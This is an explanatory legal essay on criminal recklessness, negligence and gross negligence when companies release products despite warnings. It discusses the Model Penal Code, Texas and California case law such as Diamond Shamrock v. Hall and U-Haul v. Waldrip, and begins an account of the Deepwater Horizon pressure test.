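# Recklessness and negligence when a firm deploys a product despite warnings

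## What criminal law means by recklessness and negligence

Recklessness and negligence are two grades of fault in law. A reckless person knows of a serious danger and goes ahead without good reason, while a negligent person fails to see such a danger but ought to have seen it. When a company's product kills or injures someone, the difference can decide whether anyone committed a crime, which crime, and how much the company must pay in damages.

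Criminal liability depends heavily on what people inside the company knew beforehand. Often someone had learned of the particular danger from a test result, an alert, a complaint or an engineer's objection. Managers who understood such a warning and released the product anyway are in a different legal position from managers who never heard of it, even if the product and the accident are identical. The basic definitions of recklessness and negligence concern individual people. How a company, which has no mind of its own, can "know" anything is a separate problem.

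In the United States those definitions mostly come from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, published in 1962. The Code is not law, but many states base their definitions of mental states on it. Older American law used vaguer phrases such as "malice aforethought", and some states still do. In a 2003 essay, *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, the law professor Kenneth Simons gives the example of a Massachusetts nanny on trial for murdering a baby. To find "malice", the jury had to decide whether a reasonable person, knowing what she knew, would have known that her act created a substantial risk of death. Simons points out that this test treats ordinary carelessness as malice. Taken literally, it would make a beginning driver guilty of murder for changing lanes without checking the blind spot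 and killing someone.

### The four mental states

Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* replaces the old vocabulary with four terms. For crimes that involve causing harm, they work like this:

- A person acts *purposely* if causing the harm is his "conscious object". He is trying to do it.
- A person acts *knowingly* if he is aware that the harm is "practically certain" to follow from what he does, whether or not he wants it. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on its cargo knowingly kills the pilot.
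- A person acts *recklessly* if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of the harm.
- A person acts *negligently* if he "should be aware" of a substantial and unjustifiable risk but is not.

The terms are ranked by culpability, with purpose the most serious, so a prosecutor who has to prove recklessness can also succeed by proving knowledge or purpose. If a statute names no mental state, the default under the Code is recklessness, and negligence is not enough. Not all states adopted that default. Simons cites a 1997 survey in which eleven states used recklessness as the default and six used negligence, while many others that had adopted the Code's scheme had no default.

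Causing a death recklessly is manslaughter, and causing one negligently is the lesser crime of negligent homicide. Recklessness can also be criminal when nobody dies. Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, notes that the same act, done with the same state of mind, is a second-degree felony if the victim dies and the misdemeanour of endangerment if everyone survives.

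### Taking recklessness apart

The definition of recklessness packs five requirements into two sentences, and a defendant who escapes any one of them is not reckless.

The first requirement is *awareness*, because the disregard has to be conscious. The test is subjective, so the jury must decide what the defendant actually realised. What a sensible person would have realised is only evidence of that. Jurors may well disbelieve an experienced engineer who claims not to have understood a failed test, but if they believe him, the awareness requirement is not met.

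The risk must also be *substantial*, a term the Code doesn't define with a number. Simons describes two ways to read it. One sets a fixed threshold, say 5%, and a person who thinks the risk is lower cannot be reckless, however bad his reasons. On the other reading, the threshold depends on how serious the harm is, so a 1% risk of death might count while a 1% risk of a bruise would not. Colorado's supreme court took the second view in *People v. Hall* (2000). It gave the example of pointing a revolver with one bullet in it at someone's head and pulling the trigger, which creates a substantial risk of death even though the chance is no more than one in six.

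The risk must also be *unjustifiable*. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which covers a state law modelled on the Code, reprints the drafters' best-known example. A surgeon performs an operation that he knows will very likely kill the patient, but he reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. The risk is substantial and he is aware of it, yet he is not reckless, because he has a good enough reason to take it. Robinson makes the same point with dynamite. Blasting may be acceptable to build a hospital but may be unacceptable to entertain an explosives club, even if the danger to bystanders is the same.

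Alexander and Ferzan, in *The Essence of Culpability* (2009), argue that "substantial" is not a separate condition from "unjustifiable". Simons is sympathetic and raises the possibility of deleting the word "substantial". On this view, even a tiny risk of death would be enough if the person had no reason to take it.

*Disregarding* a risk may require more than going ahead despite it. In *People v. Reagan* (1999), an employer had workers near a dangerous pressurised water pipe. It had consulted city officials and warned the workers to keep away. New York's highest court held that this was not reckless endangerment, because the defendants had taken steps to avert the risk. A company that responds to a warning with a partial fix will want to rely on the decision. The scope of that reasoning is unclear, particularly when someone takes precautions, sees that the remaining danger is substantial,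 and carries on.

Last, ignoring the risk must be a *gross deviation* from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in the same situation. Jurors weigh the size and nature of the risk, the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the defendant knew about, then decide whether the conduct was bad enough to condemn. The drafters admitted that they could not state this judgment in a way "that does not beg the question in the last analysis". This part of the definition is an objective test because it compares the defendant's behavior with a law-abiding person's.

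Under the Code, criminal negligence requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as recklessness does, and it also keeps the requirement of a gross deviation. The person's failure to notice the risk must depart grossly from the care a reasonable person would take, whereas civil negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care. The Code's definitions refer to a "law-abiding" person for recklessness and a "reasonable" person for negligence, but Simons reports that the drafters do not seem to have meant anything by the change of wording. The main difference between the two mental states is therefore that a reckless person is aware of the risk and a negligent person is not.

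A state can set a lower standard for criminal liability. Hawaii's legislature, for example, added an offence of negligent homicide based on "simple negligence", which is essentially the civil standard. Civil courts also use gross negligence, which differs from both simple and criminal negligence and varies between states.

### One brake test and several kinds of manager

An invented case shows how much depends on awareness. A lift maker tests a new brake, and it fails once in every 10,000 stops. An emergency catch usually holds the car, but the engineers estimate in their report that in one brake failure in 1,000 the catch will not hold and somebody will be killed. The firm is about to deliver 100 lifts that will each make 500 stops a day, or 50,000 stops in total, so there will be about five brake failures a day and one death roughly every 200 days. A better brake exists, but fitting it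 would delay delivery by a month. The managers approve the delivery, and a passenger dies the following spring.

Those facts stay fixed, and only the managers' knowledge and beliefs change.

Suppose they read the report, did the multiplication, understood that people would probably die, and shipped anyway to avoid a month's delay. This is recklessness, because they were aware of a large risk, had a poor reason for taking it, and did nothing to reduce it. A jury could easily call that a gross deviation.

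The managers might even have killed knowingly, though a prosecutor would have a stronger case for recklessness. Over three years the expected number of deaths is between five and six, and the chance of no deaths is below half a percent. Managers who had worked this out would be aware that a death was "practically certain", which on a literal reading meets the definition of knowledge. One reason to distrust that reading is that the definition has no word like "unjustifiable", so it would also cover the builder of a very long bridge who knows from past projects that some worker will almost certainly die.

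Now suppose the managers left the report unopened in their inboxes and had no idea the brake had a problem. They are not reckless, because they could not disregard a risk they were unaware of. They may well be negligent in the criminal sense, because a reasonable manager would read the brake report before putting people in the lift, and failing to do so is arguably a gross deviation from proper care.

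Or suppose the laboratory mixed up two files and sent the managers a clean result for this brake. They read it, believed it, and had no reason to doubt it. They are neither reckless nor negligent. If the report had contained a small inconsistency that a very careful reader would have caught, missing it might be ordinary negligence in a civil suit but would not be a crime under the Code.

Managers who read the report but drew the wrong conclusion are hard to classify. They saw "one in 10,000", thought that 99.99% sounded excellent, never multiplied by the number of stops, and sincerely believed that the danger was negligible. Lawyers usually distinguish recklessness from negligence by whether a person was aware of the risk, but these managers knew there was some risk and did not think it was substantial.

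Simons collects cases in which American courts reached different conclusions about defendants who may have thought their conduct carried little or no risk. A New York defendant in *People v. Strong* (1975) claimed that he could stop a person's heartbeat and then stab them without doing harm. He put three knives and a hatchet into a man's chest, and the man died. The state's highest court held that the jury should have had the option of convicting him only of negligent homicide, since he might have failed to perceive the risk. An Arizona court in 1997 similarly found no conscious awareness of the risk in a boy who was sure he could ride a shopping trolley on two wheels through a busy car park without hitting anything. But in *Yates v. State* (1981), a Texas court upheld a reckless manslaughter verdict against a man who drew a loaded gun in a contest to see whether a woman could flip open a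 knife faster. It seems not to have mattered whether he thought the danger was minimal.

### What exactly must the person be aware of?

Those cases conflict because the Code's text is ambiguous. To be reckless, a person must consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". That could mean he has to realise that the risk is both substantial and unjustifiable, or it could mean he only has to know the facts that make it so, such as the failure rate and the number of stops, and the jury decides whether the risk meets that description. On the second reading, the managers who misjudged the number are reckless, since they knew those facts. But Simons warns that this reading brings recklessness much closer to negligence, because it blames people for failing to draw a conclusion.

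As for "unjustifiable", Simons thinks it is fairly clear that a defendant should not escape liability because he believed the risk was worth taking. Otherwise the most callous managers, who sincerely think a month's sales are worth a life, would have the best defence. The legal scholar Joshua Dressler disagrees, and would require proof that the defendant realised his conduct was very likely unjustifiable.

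Simons follows David Treiman's *Recklessness and the Model Penal Code* (1981) in concluding that the person very likely does have to see that the risk is substantial, though he need not use that word. A speeding driver who sees a pedestrian and says that he can probably avoid him, but that it's worth the risk anyway, has plainly thought about a substantial risk. Australia's federal criminal code explicitly treats "substantial" and "unjustifiable" differently. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *5.4 Recklessness*, the person must be "aware of a substantial risk", and whether taking it was unjustifiable, given the circumstances he knew about, is a separate question of fact.

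If that reading is right, the managers who sincerely thought the danger was insignificant were negligent at most, though a jury does not have to believe that they thought so. Treiman also suggests that people who realise they have little idea how big a risk is may already count as conscious of a substantial one, at least if they see that it could well be large. On that view, managers who looked at the failure rate, knew they didn't understand what it meant for passengers, and signed anyway could be reckless.

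Another question is how specific the awareness must be. Everyone who drives knows that driving too fast can kill, and some courts have come close to holding that this general knowledge makes every speeding driver reckless about the particular person he hits. In a 2001 Texas case, a woman speeding in the wrong lane as she came to the top of a hill hit a car she could not have seen. She was guilty of reckless manslaughter. Colorado's supreme court upheld a finding of reckless child abuse against a drunk driver who did not know there were children in the car he hit, because he had disregarded the risk that children would be in any of the cars on the road.

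Simons objects that if general knowledge of danger were enough for recklessness, most negligence would become recklessness. Anyone who phones while driving knows that distraction causes accidents, and every lift maker knows that brakes can fail. A test showing that a particular brake fails once in 10,000 stops gives the maker a different kind of knowledge. Red flags like this carry so much weight as evidence because they let a prosecutor prove awareness of a particular risk without relying on common industry knowledge.

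The managers might have read and understood the report in March, then forgotten it by the time they approved the delivery in September. Simons treats forgetting as unresolved. It seems wrong to excuse a bank robber who forgets he is carrying a loaded gun but right to go easier on a parent who forgets a child is in the car, and it is hard to state a rule that gives both answers.

### Does failing to notice deserve punishment?

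Several philosophers of law, of whom Alexander and Ferzan are the best known, think that negligence should not be a crime. In *Negligence*, a chapter of their book *Crime and Culpability*, they define true negligence as creating an unreasonable risk inadvertently, and hold that noticing the risk turns it into recklessness. They argue that people deserve punishment for what they choose, and that someone who hasn't noticed a risk hasn't chosen to impose it. Nor could she have decided to notice it, because people cannot decide to think about something that has not crossed their minds. A driver who doesn't know that her tyres are faulty controls her decision to drive, but not the extra risk from the tyres. *Against Negligence Liability* (Ferzan and Alexander 2011) also attacks the reasonable person test as arbitrary. The Code's commentary is open to this objection, since it lets jurors take into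 account that a defendant was blind or had just suffered a blow to the head, but not his intelligence or temperament.

The Code's drafters answered that people have an extra reason to stop and think before they act if they know that careless inattention can lead to a conviction. They still regarded negligence as an exceptional basis for conviction, suitable for a few crimes and often for lighter sentences.

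That answer shows that punishing negligence could be useful, but not that anyone deserves it. H. L. A. Hart, the British legal philosopher, met the objection more directly. He asked whether the accused failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and whether this particular person, with his own capacities, could have taken them. If the answer to both is yes, Hart saw nothing unfair in blaming him, because he could have stopped to think and didn't. *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish* (2011) lists this unused capacity among the standard grounds for blaming people who never noticed a risk, along with defects of character and earlier failures to correct them. *Negligence and Culpability*, a reply to Alexander and Ferzan, instead separates being blameworthy from deserving to suffer, so a negligent person can be a fair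 target for blame even if he does not deserve punishment in the strict sense.

The control argument is strongest for split-second lapses, such as a driver glancing away, and much weaker for a company preparing a product. The managers had months in which they could have thought of, and adopted, a rule that nobody approves a delivery before reading the brake report. The risk may not have occurred to them on the day they signed, but that was partly a result of how they had chosen to work.

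Requiring awareness for recklessness can also favour firms that don't investigate. A firm that tests its brakes and then makes a bad decision can be reckless, but a firm that never tests them cannot be aware of what the tests would have shown. George Fletcher, another criminal law theorist whom Simons cites, however, thinks a car manufacturer that negligently fails to investigate safety at all is more culpable than one that investigates and then strikes the wrong balance between cost and safety.

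English law once classed both knowing risk-takers and people who gave no thought to a risk as reckless, but later abandoned that approach. In *R v Caldwell*, reported in 1982, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that a person was reckless about damaging property if he created a risk of damage that would have been obvious to a reasonable adult and either recognised the risk or gave it no thought. Oddly, a person who had thought about the risk and wrongly concluded that there was none might not count as reckless.

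The House of Lords abandoned the *Caldwell* test in *R v G* (2003), a case about two boys, aged 11 and 12, who set fire to some newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic bin and left. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. Both sides agreed at the trial that neither boy had realised the fire might spread, according to the Law Gazette's set of case reports, *Disclosure of information by prosecution*. Under *Caldwell* their age made no difference, and the jury convicted them. The House of Lords overturned the convictions. The judges held that a person who genuinely does not see a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but that this should not expose him to conviction for a serious crime.

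For criminal damage in England, a person is now reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will happen and it is unreasonable to take that risk in the circumstances he knows about. The test does not require the risk to be substantial, so the lift managers who saw a small risk and dismissed it would find it harder to argue that they were merely negligent. Some objected to how completely the test had returned to the defendant's own perceptions. After *R v G*, Crosby, a law lecturer at Teesside University, argued for a test that takes account of what the defendant was capable of seeing, without bringing *Caldwell* back.

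### Avoiding the answer, and proving what someone knew

A manager who suspects bad news might tell the laboratory to hold the brake results until after the launch. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. Under section 2.02(7) of the Code, a person who sees a "high probability" that something is true counts as knowing it, unless he sincerely believes the opposite. A manager who is fairly sure that the brake is defective therefore legally knows it, even without seeing the results. Simons finds the clause badly drafted. If "high" means more than 50%, it is hard to see how anyone could think a fact probable and also believe it false. The clause also doesn't require that the person deliberately avoided finding out, although it was meant to address such avoidance. Many courts use a looser version in which suspicion is enough. A manager whose worry is too vague to count as knowledge may still have been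 aware of a substantial risk, which is enough for recklessness.

American law has three main standards of proof. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the crime, including the mental state, beyond a reasonable doubt. In most civil suits, the claimant needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence falls in between, and many states require it before a jury may award punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation and meant to punish the defendant. An email suggesting that the managers probably understood the brake report could be enough to win a civil suit against their company but too little to convict any of them.

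## A Texas refinery explosion and the meaning of gross negligence

Most people who sue a company for carelessness claim ordinary negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Gross negligence is more serious, and American states define it differently. In Texas, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant actually knew of the danger and didn't care, while in California extremely careless conduct can be enough even if the defendant didn't know of the danger.

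Charles Hall worked at Diamond Shamrock's oil refinery in Dumas, Texas, and died after a gas compressor exploded there in April 1996. The company knew that liquid could make the compressor explode and that liquid had flooded into the unit that day. Workers spent hours draining it, but some was still in the pipes when Hall's crew restarted the compressor. A jury found the company grossly negligent and set damages at $42.5 million. In 2005 the Texas Supreme Court threw out the verdict, and Hall's widow, Donna, won nothing from the suit.

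### How the liquid got into the compressor

The compressor squeezed hydrocarbon vapour so that the refinery could extract propane and butane from it. Liquids barely compress, so even a small amount can crack the cylinder and release gas that catches fire. That had happened twice at the refinery about thirty years earlier, when very cold weather condensed vapour in the suction line, the pipe leading into the compressor. In *Diamond Shamrock Refining Co., L.P. v. Donna Hall*, Justice Nathan Hecht described how the company designed the later unit to prevent a repeat. A large drum on the suction line collected any liquid and had a viewing window for the crew, an alarm, and a switch that was supposed to turn the compressor off automatically.

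On the day of the accident, the hydrocracker, another part of the refinery, overheated during a restart and sent the drum more liquid than it could drain. The alarm sounded. The hydrocracker's operator asked a foreman for permission to divert the flow. The foreman refused, but the operator diverted it anyway. The automatic switch failed, so the crew shut the compressor down by hand.

Emptying the drum took several hours. The liquid drained into a second drum underground, and pumps moved it from there into the discharge line, the pipe leading out of the compressor. Outgoing vapour would normally have swept the liquid away, but the compressor was off. The line sloped back towards the compressor, and a check valve, a one-way flap, was supposed to stop liquid running back, but the flap had come off and nobody on the crew knew.

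Hall and two other men took over the job at a shift change. By the time they finished it, the pumps had moved 456 barrels. The men looked through the drum's window, opened small drain valves on the suction line, and found no liquid. They then followed every step of the restart procedure, which did not include checking the discharge line. When they opened the discharge valve, the liquid behind it rushed through a connecting pipe into the compressor, which began making noises that one of the men compared to cannon fire. The compressor exploded before they could cut off the fuel. All three men were severely burned, and Hall died eight days later.

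### Why the court found no gross negligence

Texas employers with workers' compensation coverage are mostly immune from lawsuits over injuries at work. But if a worker dies, the family can sue for exemplary damages, the Texas name for punitive damages, if the employer caused the death intentionally or through gross negligence. Donna Hall therefore had to prove more than ordinary negligence to win.

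The definition she had to meet comes from the Texas Supreme Court's *Transportation Ins. Co. v. Moriel* (1994), and the state legislature has since written it into statute. It has two parts:

- *Extreme risk.* Viewed from the defendant's standpoint at the time, the conduct involved an extreme degree of risk, considering how likely the harm was and how bad it would be. This is an objective test.
- *Actual awareness.* The defendant was actually aware of the risk and went ahead anyway with "conscious indifference to the rights, safety, or welfare of others". This is a subjective test.

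In 1995 the legislature also began to require clear and convincing evidence, the intermediate standard of proof.

The first part excludes everyday carelessness, since an extreme risk is one likely to cause serious injury. The law firm Lewis Brisbois, in *Texas Supreme Court Issues Opinion Curtailing Gross Negligence Claims* (2019), describes a case in which the court overturned a gross negligence finding against a high-school student who caused a road accident. Driving too fast or failing to keep a proper lookout in an ordinary accident did not create an extreme enough risk.

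The refinery's best defence was on the second part. Paul Green, an appeal judge who sided with the company in *Hall v. Diamond Shamrock Refining Co., LP*, accepted that a jury could find an extreme risk. But he saw no evidence that anyone in the company was aware that the system, as designed, would let liquid into the compressor.

The Supreme Court agreed. Hecht defined the risk narrowly, as liquid collecting in the discharge line while the compressor was off and being sucked in on restart. The company had learned from the earlier explosions to guard the suction side, and on the day of this one the crew shut the compressor down before any liquid reached it from that side. The company had also known that liquid could run backwards on the discharge side and had installed the check valve to stop it, which had worked for fifteen years. One operator had reported that the valve was leaking, and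 nobody repaired it, but Hecht found nothing to suggest that the company knew the leak could cause an explosion.

He acknowledged that the company may have been negligent in not taking further precautions. To prove gross negligence, a plaintiff must show that the defendant knew about the peril and that "his acts or omissions demonstrate that he did not care".

### Was it ordinary negligence?

A common approach to that question is the Hand formula, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If B is less than P × L, failing to take the precaution is negligent.

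After the explosion, the refinery fitted drain valves that would reveal any liquid in the discharge line. The figures here are invented because, according to the transcript of the Texas Supreme Court's *Diamond Shamrock v. Hall* (2003), the company's lawyer told the judges he knew of no evidence putting odds on liquid entering the compressor. Suppose the valves cost $50,000, last fifteen years, and cut the chance of an explosion over that time from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000. Suppose also that an explosion would cost $30 million in deaths, injuries and damage. The expected saving is $30 million × (0.005 − 0.0005), or $135,000, which is more than the valves cost, so leaving them off would be negligent. If the valves instead cut the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the expected saving would be $27,000 and leaving them off would be reasonable.

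Courts rarely have numbers this clear, and they usually just ask jurors what a reasonable person would have done. Negligence doesn't depend on whether anyone at the refinery did the calculation. A manager who never thought about drain valves is as negligent as one who worked out the figures and decided to save the money. But the Texas test for gross negligence would treat the two very differently.

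### Does any effort defeat the claim?

Donna Hall complained that the company was in effect asking for "one free explosion". Hecht replied that an explosion was hardly free, because it threatened the whole refinery and everyone in it. This is true but doesn't prove much. A drunk driver doesn't want to crash either, and accidents are nearly always bad for business. If that were a defence, hardly any company could be grossly negligent.

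Hecht had pressed the same point at oral argument before the Texas Supreme Court. He asked whether the widow had to prove that the company built or ran the plant without caring whether it blew up. Her lawyer, Joe Lovell, called that an overstatement. In his view, she only had to prove that the company was indifferent to the particular things it knew it must do to prevent an explosion. Lovell's version fits better with how people take risks, since most people who take them hope no harm will result.

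Older Texas law came close to treating any effort as a complete defence. Gross negligence used to require an "entire want of care", and the Texas Supreme Court noted in *Williams v. Steves Industries* that judges once took this to mean no care at all. In *Burk Royalty v. Walls* (1981), the court shifted its focus to the defendant's state of mind. It also recognised that requiring plaintiffs to produce direct evidence of what a defendant was thinking would let outrageous conduct go unpunished. In *Lee Lewis Construction v. Harrison* (2001), it upheld a gross negligence verdict against a building contractor that had a safety programme. The superintendent knew that men were working high on a hospital building without independent lifelines.

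Hecht contrasted Hall's case with two others in which companies had made some effort at safety but were still grossly negligent. Seminole Pipeline had a safety system for the liquid gas it stored in an underground salt dome, but its own employees testified that they knew the system was inadequate while the company kept adding storage. Mobil took great care to protect its own employees from benzene but intentionally did nothing for the contract workers beside them. Hecht thought the refinery was more like the defendant in *Louisiana-Pacific v. Andrade* (1999), whose employees wrongly believed that someone had cut the power to an overhead crane.

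So a weak precaution does not automatically defeat a gross negligence claim. The most important factor seems to be whether the people relying on the precaution believed it worked. A company that restarts the compressor knowing that a valve is bad can be grossly negligent, but if it trusted the valve, it is negligent at most.

That makes the operator's old report about the leaking valve the most awkward fact in the case. At the argument, Justice Harriet O'Neill asked what would follow if there had been a memo that the check valve was broken and nobody had fixed it. The company's lawyer, William Boyce, conceded that this might be a different case if the company had also understood that liquid could get into the discharge side. But by Hecht's account, the company knew that without a check valve, liquid pumped into the line would run back into the compressor. The real case differed from O'Neill's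 hypothetical mainly because the operator's report was less clear than the memo she imagined.

Lovell had other evidence. One operator testified that his boss had told him in the 1980s that liquid could collect in that part of the line and rupture the compressor. Crews at a similar compressor elsewhere in the refinery had to open a drain valve before restarting. Boyce repeatedly pointed out that liquid had never accumulated there in hundreds or perhaps thousands of start-ups, and Lovell answered that nobody had sent so much liquid over before.

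The court was probably right that nobody at the refinery was knowingly risking the men's lives that afternoon. But to overturn the verdict, which ten of the twelve jurors had reached in the widow's favor, it also had to conclude that no reasonable juror could have firmly believed otherwise, and that is less obvious.

Later courts may also read the decision too generously. The law firm Pappas Grubbs, in *Appeals Reversal Awarded in Employers Liability for Gross Negligence Case*, describes an appeal court that followed the decision soon afterwards. The firm concludes that gross negligence will be hard to prove against an employer whose general policies would have prevented the death if workers had followed them. This would make even an unread safety manual a good defence, except that the firm assumes the employer enforces its policies and that they have worked before.

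### A rental truck with "no parking brake"

In *U-Haul International, Inc. v. Talmadge Waldrip* (2012), the same court applied the test to a warning that never reached management. Justice Dale Wainwright's opinion describes an eighteen-year-old rental truck with more than 233,000 miles on it. Waldrip parked the truck on a slight slope in September 2006. As he climbed out, it rolled over him and dragged him about sixty feet. Experts for both sides agreed that the parking brake did not work.

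A year earlier, after a customer complained, U-Haul recorded in its repair database that the truck had "no parking brake". U-Haul said the entry referred only to the indicator light, and the employee who repaired the light testified that he had checked the brake itself and found it working. Soon afterwards, a renter named Ignacio Reveles drove the truck from Florida to Texas and put wooden blocks behind the back tyres because it had rolled backwards with the brake on. He testified that he reported the problem at both ends of the trip, but U-Haul's record of his helpline call mentioned only a flat battery.

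The jury found two U-Haul companies grossly negligent, and after applying a statutory cap the trial judge ordered each to pay $11.76 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court ruled out punitive damages and ordered a new trial on ordinary negligence alone. Wainwright thought the truck's history was enough for a jury to find that the parent company had notice of the danger and was negligent. To establish gross negligence, however, Waldrip had to prove that someone in management actually knew this truck might roll, and one entry in a "massive database" did not prove it. He did not have to prove that managers foresaw the exact accident or who would be hurt, but it was not enough that they knew in general that old brakes fail.

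The claim against the Texas subsidiary depended on Lynn Buck, a manager in Dallas who had hired Jason Crews to certify trucks as safe. Crews had no mechanical experience. He told the jury that a manual gearbox contains no fluid, and later admitted he was wrong. Wainwright accepted that jurors could find Crews unfit for the job and even grossly negligent in doing it. But Buck believed that the job did not need a mechanic and that U-Haul would train Crews adequately, so she was not consciously indifferent to the danger.

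Buck is in a similar position to the lift managers who read the brake report and sincerely thought the danger was negligible. Criminal courts have disagreed about how to treat such people, but the Texas civil test protects them if the belief is genuine. The test also gives a company little reason to make sure complaints at the rental desk reach anyone senior.

### Tests that ask less about the defendant's mind

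California's leading case is *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007). A fourteen-year-old girl with epilepsy drowned at a city summer camp for children with disabilities. The counsellor assigned to her had seen her have a mild seizure earlier that day, thought it had passed, and looked away briefly while she was swimming. The girl's mother had signed a form releasing the city from liability for negligence. The California Supreme Court held that such a form generally cannot release liability for gross negligence, which it defined as "want of even scant care" or "an extreme departure from the ordinary standard of conduct". A jury can apply that definition to the supervision the girl received without deciding whether the counsellor realised she was in danger.

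Under the California definition, Donna Hall's lawyers could have argued that leaving a suspect valve unrepaired was an extreme departure from good refinery practice. They might still have lost, because the hours of draining and the fifteen years without an accident would have counted as evidence of care, and a jury could have found the lapse serious but not extreme.

Texas and California differ partly in where they put the awareness requirement. Gross negligence can lead to punitive damages in Texas, so its definition there requires awareness of the danger. California requires "malice, oppression, or fraud" for punitive damages, and where a company did not intend the injury, malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard of people's safety. A company that was extremely careless but unaware of the danger may escape punitive damages in both states, though it would still be grossly negligent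 in California.

The American Law Institute, which published the Model Penal Code, also publishes the Restatements of Torts, influential summaries of civil law that define recklessness more broadly than the Code does. Under the Second Restatement (1965), a person is reckless if he knows, or has reason to know, facts that would lead a reasonable person to see a risk much greater than ordinary negligence involves, even if he does not see the risk himself. The Third Restatement (2010) is narrower, and requires that the person know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in his situation. The precaution he skipped must also have been so small a burden, compared with the risk, that skipping it showed indifference.

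The lift managers who knew the failure rate and the number of stops but never multiplied them could be reckless under either version if the danger would have been obvious to another manager. Managers who never opened the report have a better defence under the Third Restatement, because they didn't know the facts.

The Third Restatement compares cost and risk as Hand did, but requires a much bigger gap between them. In the invented refinery example, leaving out drain valves that cost $50,000 and save an expected $135,000 would be negligent but would hardly show indifference. If repairing the check valve at the next maintenance shutdown would have cost $1,000 and reduced the risk by the same amount, the expected saving would be 135 times the cost. Anyone who knew enough to see the danger and still did not order the repair would find that decision hard to justify.

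### Two tests from the US Supreme Court

*Farmer v. Brennan* (1994) concerned Dee Farmer, a transgender woman whom federal officials had placed in the general population of a men's prison. She alleged that another prisoner beat and raped her there. Under the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment, prisoners can sue officials who are deliberately indifferent to their safety. The Court defined deliberate indifference using the subjective test from criminal law, which requires that an official know facts that point to a substantial risk of serious harm and actually conclude that the risk exists.

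Jurors may infer that an official recognized a risk if it was obvious, and an official who strongly suspects the truth but refuses to check can also be liable. But an official who knew of the risk and responded reasonably is not liable, even if the prisoner is hurt. This standard deals with weak precautions better than the Texas cases' language about whether the defendant cared, because it depends on whether the response was reasonable given what the official knew. A token gesture would therefore not be enough to avoid liability.

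*Safeco v. Burr* (2007) concerned a federal credit-reporting law that allows larger awards when a company breaks it "willfully". The Court held that this includes recklessness, and it used an objective test from civil law, under which an action is reckless if it involves an unjustifiably high risk of harm that is "either known or so obvious that it should be known". Safeco, an insurer, had not told some new customers that their credit reports had kept them from getting a better rate. The Court thought Safeco had misread the law but had not been reckless, because the law was unclear and the misreading was not unreasonable. An objective test can therefore protect a defendant too, since Safeco did not have to prove what its managers had believed.

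### The tests compared, and what turns on the label

| Test | What the plaintiff or prosecutor must show | Must the defendant be aware of the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence (Hand formula) | A precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent | No |
| California gross negligence | Want of even scant care, or an extreme departure from ordinary care | No |
| Texas gross negligence | An extreme risk, actual awareness of it and conscious indifference | Yes |
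| Recklessness, Second Restatement | Knowledge of, or reason to know, facts that would alert a reasonable person to a very high risk | No |
| Recklessness, Third Restatement | Knowledge of the risk or of facts that make it obvious, and failure to take a comparatively cheap precaution | No, but the defendant must know the facts |
| Deliberate indifference (*Farmer*) | Knowledge and disregard of a substantial risk of serious harm | Yes |
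| Recklessness in *Safeco* | An unjustifiably high risk that was known or should have been obvious | No |
| Recklessness, Model Penal Code | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from law-abiding conduct | Yes |

Whether a claim can proceed at all may depend on whether the negligence was gross. A waiver that blocks a claim for ordinary negligence may not block one for gross negligence, as in Santa Barbara. Companies that drill for oil together often agree that the one running the well is liable to the others only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Texas law similarly makes emergency doctors liable only for "willful and wanton negligence", which courts have treated as much the same as gross negligence, according to Hecht in *Kristy Marsillo, D.O. v. Robin Dunnick*.

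A finding of gross negligence also affects how much a defendant pays, though often by less than the jury intended. Texas caps most punitive awards at the greater of $200,000 or twice the plaintiff's economic losses plus up to $750,000 for other losses. The judge in Donna Hall's case had excluded all evidence of her actual losses, so the cap reduced the jury's $42.5 million award to $200,000, which the Supreme Court later threw out. Gross negligence can also increase government penalties, as it did for BP after the Deepwater Horizon spill.

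California does not allow insurance to cover punitive damages, but the Texas Supreme Court held in 2008 that state policy did not prevent an employer's insurer from covering them when a worker died through gross negligence. An employer in Texas may therefore not have to pay the damages itself.

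## The failed pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was an oil rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on the evening of 20 April 2010, killing eleven men. It sank two days later, and oil escaped from the well for 87 days. Less than two hours before the explosion, the men in charge had finished a long safety test and concluded that the well was sealed, even though one of their gauges showed that it wasn't.

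BP ran the Macondo well. Transocean owned the rig and employed its crew, while Halliburton supplied the cement and some of the staff who watched the well data. Carl Barbier, a federal judge in New Orleans, heard the civil case in 2013 without a jury. In his *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2014), he found all three companies at fault but only BP grossly negligent, although Transocean's crew had seen the same gauges and accepted the same test result.

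### What a negative pressure test is for

By 20 April the drilling was over, and the rig was getting ready to leave so that BP could come back later and produce the oil. The weight of the drilling mud in the well had kept the oil and gas in the rock. Before leaving, the crew had to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is lighter. After that, only the steel casing and the cement at the bottom would keep the oil and gas out of the well.

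A negative pressure test checks whether a well's cement and casing can hold back oil and gas without the weight of the drilling mud, while the crew can still pump mud back in or shut the well with the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. The crew replaces mud in the upper part of the well with seawater, which is lighter, until the pressure inside the well is lower than the pressure of the oil and gas outside it. They then bleed off any pressure at the top and wait. If the well is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows out. If pressure builds or fluid flows out, something is leaking into the well.

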